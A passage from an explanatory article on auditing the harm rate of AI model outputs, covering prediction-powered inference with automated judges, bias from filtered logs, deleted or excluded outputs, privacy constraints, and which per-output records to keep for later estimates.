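| PPI++ with the best λ | About 450 | About 270 |

With the first judge, the two simpler methods do worse than using the human verdicts alone, because the judge makes more mistakes than there are harmful outputs. PPI++ still helps, making the 10,000 human verdicts as informative as about 14,500 would be alone. With the second judge, they are as informative as about 40,000. For rare harm, reducing false alarms therefore helps far more than having the judge grade more outputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.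 In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ also degraded more gradually as the judge got worse.

None of this works if the human verdicts come from the filtered log, because prediction-powered inference assumes that humans judged a random subset, as Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong point out. In the log, 1,500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the first judge would flag only about 1,390, so it would appear to flag too few. An analyst who adjusted for this would estimate that 1.84% of the dropped outputs are harmful, six times the true figure. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation fix the sampling scheme in advance, though some newer methods use earlier verdicts to choose which cases humans judge next.

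Real projects suggest that an audit still needs substantial human work, even when a model reads the logs. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, had a language model read nearly 3,000 incident logs from a British police force for signs of mental illness, addiction and homelessness. The model reported these signs more often than human readers did. Correcting for this took a lot of human review and still left considerable uncertainty, even though signs of mental illness appeared in about one log in five, which is far more often than harmful outputs usually occur.

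### Outputs the audit cannot reach

The guarantee covers only outputs that had a chance of selection and that reviewers could open. If users had deleted 200 of the 10,000 sampled outputs before anyone read them, the number of harmful outputs in the sample could be anywhere from 30, if none of the 200 was harmful, to 230, if all of them were. The harm rate could then be anywhere from 0.45% to 2.43%, before allowing for sampling error. With only 2% of the sample missing, the analyst could not tell whether the harm rate was below a 1% limit without assuming something about why users delete chats.

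It is better to report the 200 deleted outputs as missing than to replace them with surviving ones, which would only hide the problem. Better still, the operator can select outputs at random as the model produces them and have an automated judge grade them immediately. A later deletion could then remove the text but leave an anonymous verdict in the tally, if the law and the company's promises to its users allow it.

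A random audit cannot sample all traffic, because business customers may have contracts that forbid storage, and other users may refuse to let the company study their chats. OpenAI's published rates, for example, come from uniform samples of traffic that excludes such groups. If 30% of outputs go to people who refused, and the audit finds a harm rate of 0.4% among the rest, the overall rate is 0.4% only if both groups have the same harm rate. If outputs to people who refused are harmful twice as often, the overall rate is 0.52%. The company can at least count the excluded outputs, so that readers know how much of the traffic the audit represents.

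Privacy rules can also make the verdicts less accurate. Before Relins and Birks received the police logs, the force removed every word not on an approved list, or 6.9% of the text. They also had to run a fairly small model on a single graphics card inside a secure facility, because they could not send the logs to an outside service. An auditor who works under such rules should measure the judge's errors under the same conditions.

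### What to keep when the text is gone

An operator can't audit text it has already erased, but it can still make estimates later if it keeps a short record of each output. At 50 bytes each, the records for a million outputs would take up 50 megabytes.

| Record for every output | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| A serial number from a counter outside the log | Establish the total and notice missing entries |
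| The classifier's score, and the classifier's version | Weight by score band, and aim later audits at the right outputs |
| The probability that the system would keep or audit the output | Weight the output correctly if someone judges it |
| The reason it was kept, such as a high score, a user report or the audit | Separate random selections from all the others |

For each sampled item, Dobi and colleagues store its weight, along with the versions of the model, policy and instructions that produced its verdict.

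If the log omits the reason for recording each output, an audit's estimate can be wrong. Suppose an engineer searches the dropped outputs for alarming keywords, finds 50 harmful ones, and saves them in the same file as the 30 from the audit. An analyst who gave all 80 a weight of 99 would report a harm rate of 0.94%, about twice the correct estimate. If the reasons are recorded, the analyst can leave out the 50, because the random sample already represents them.
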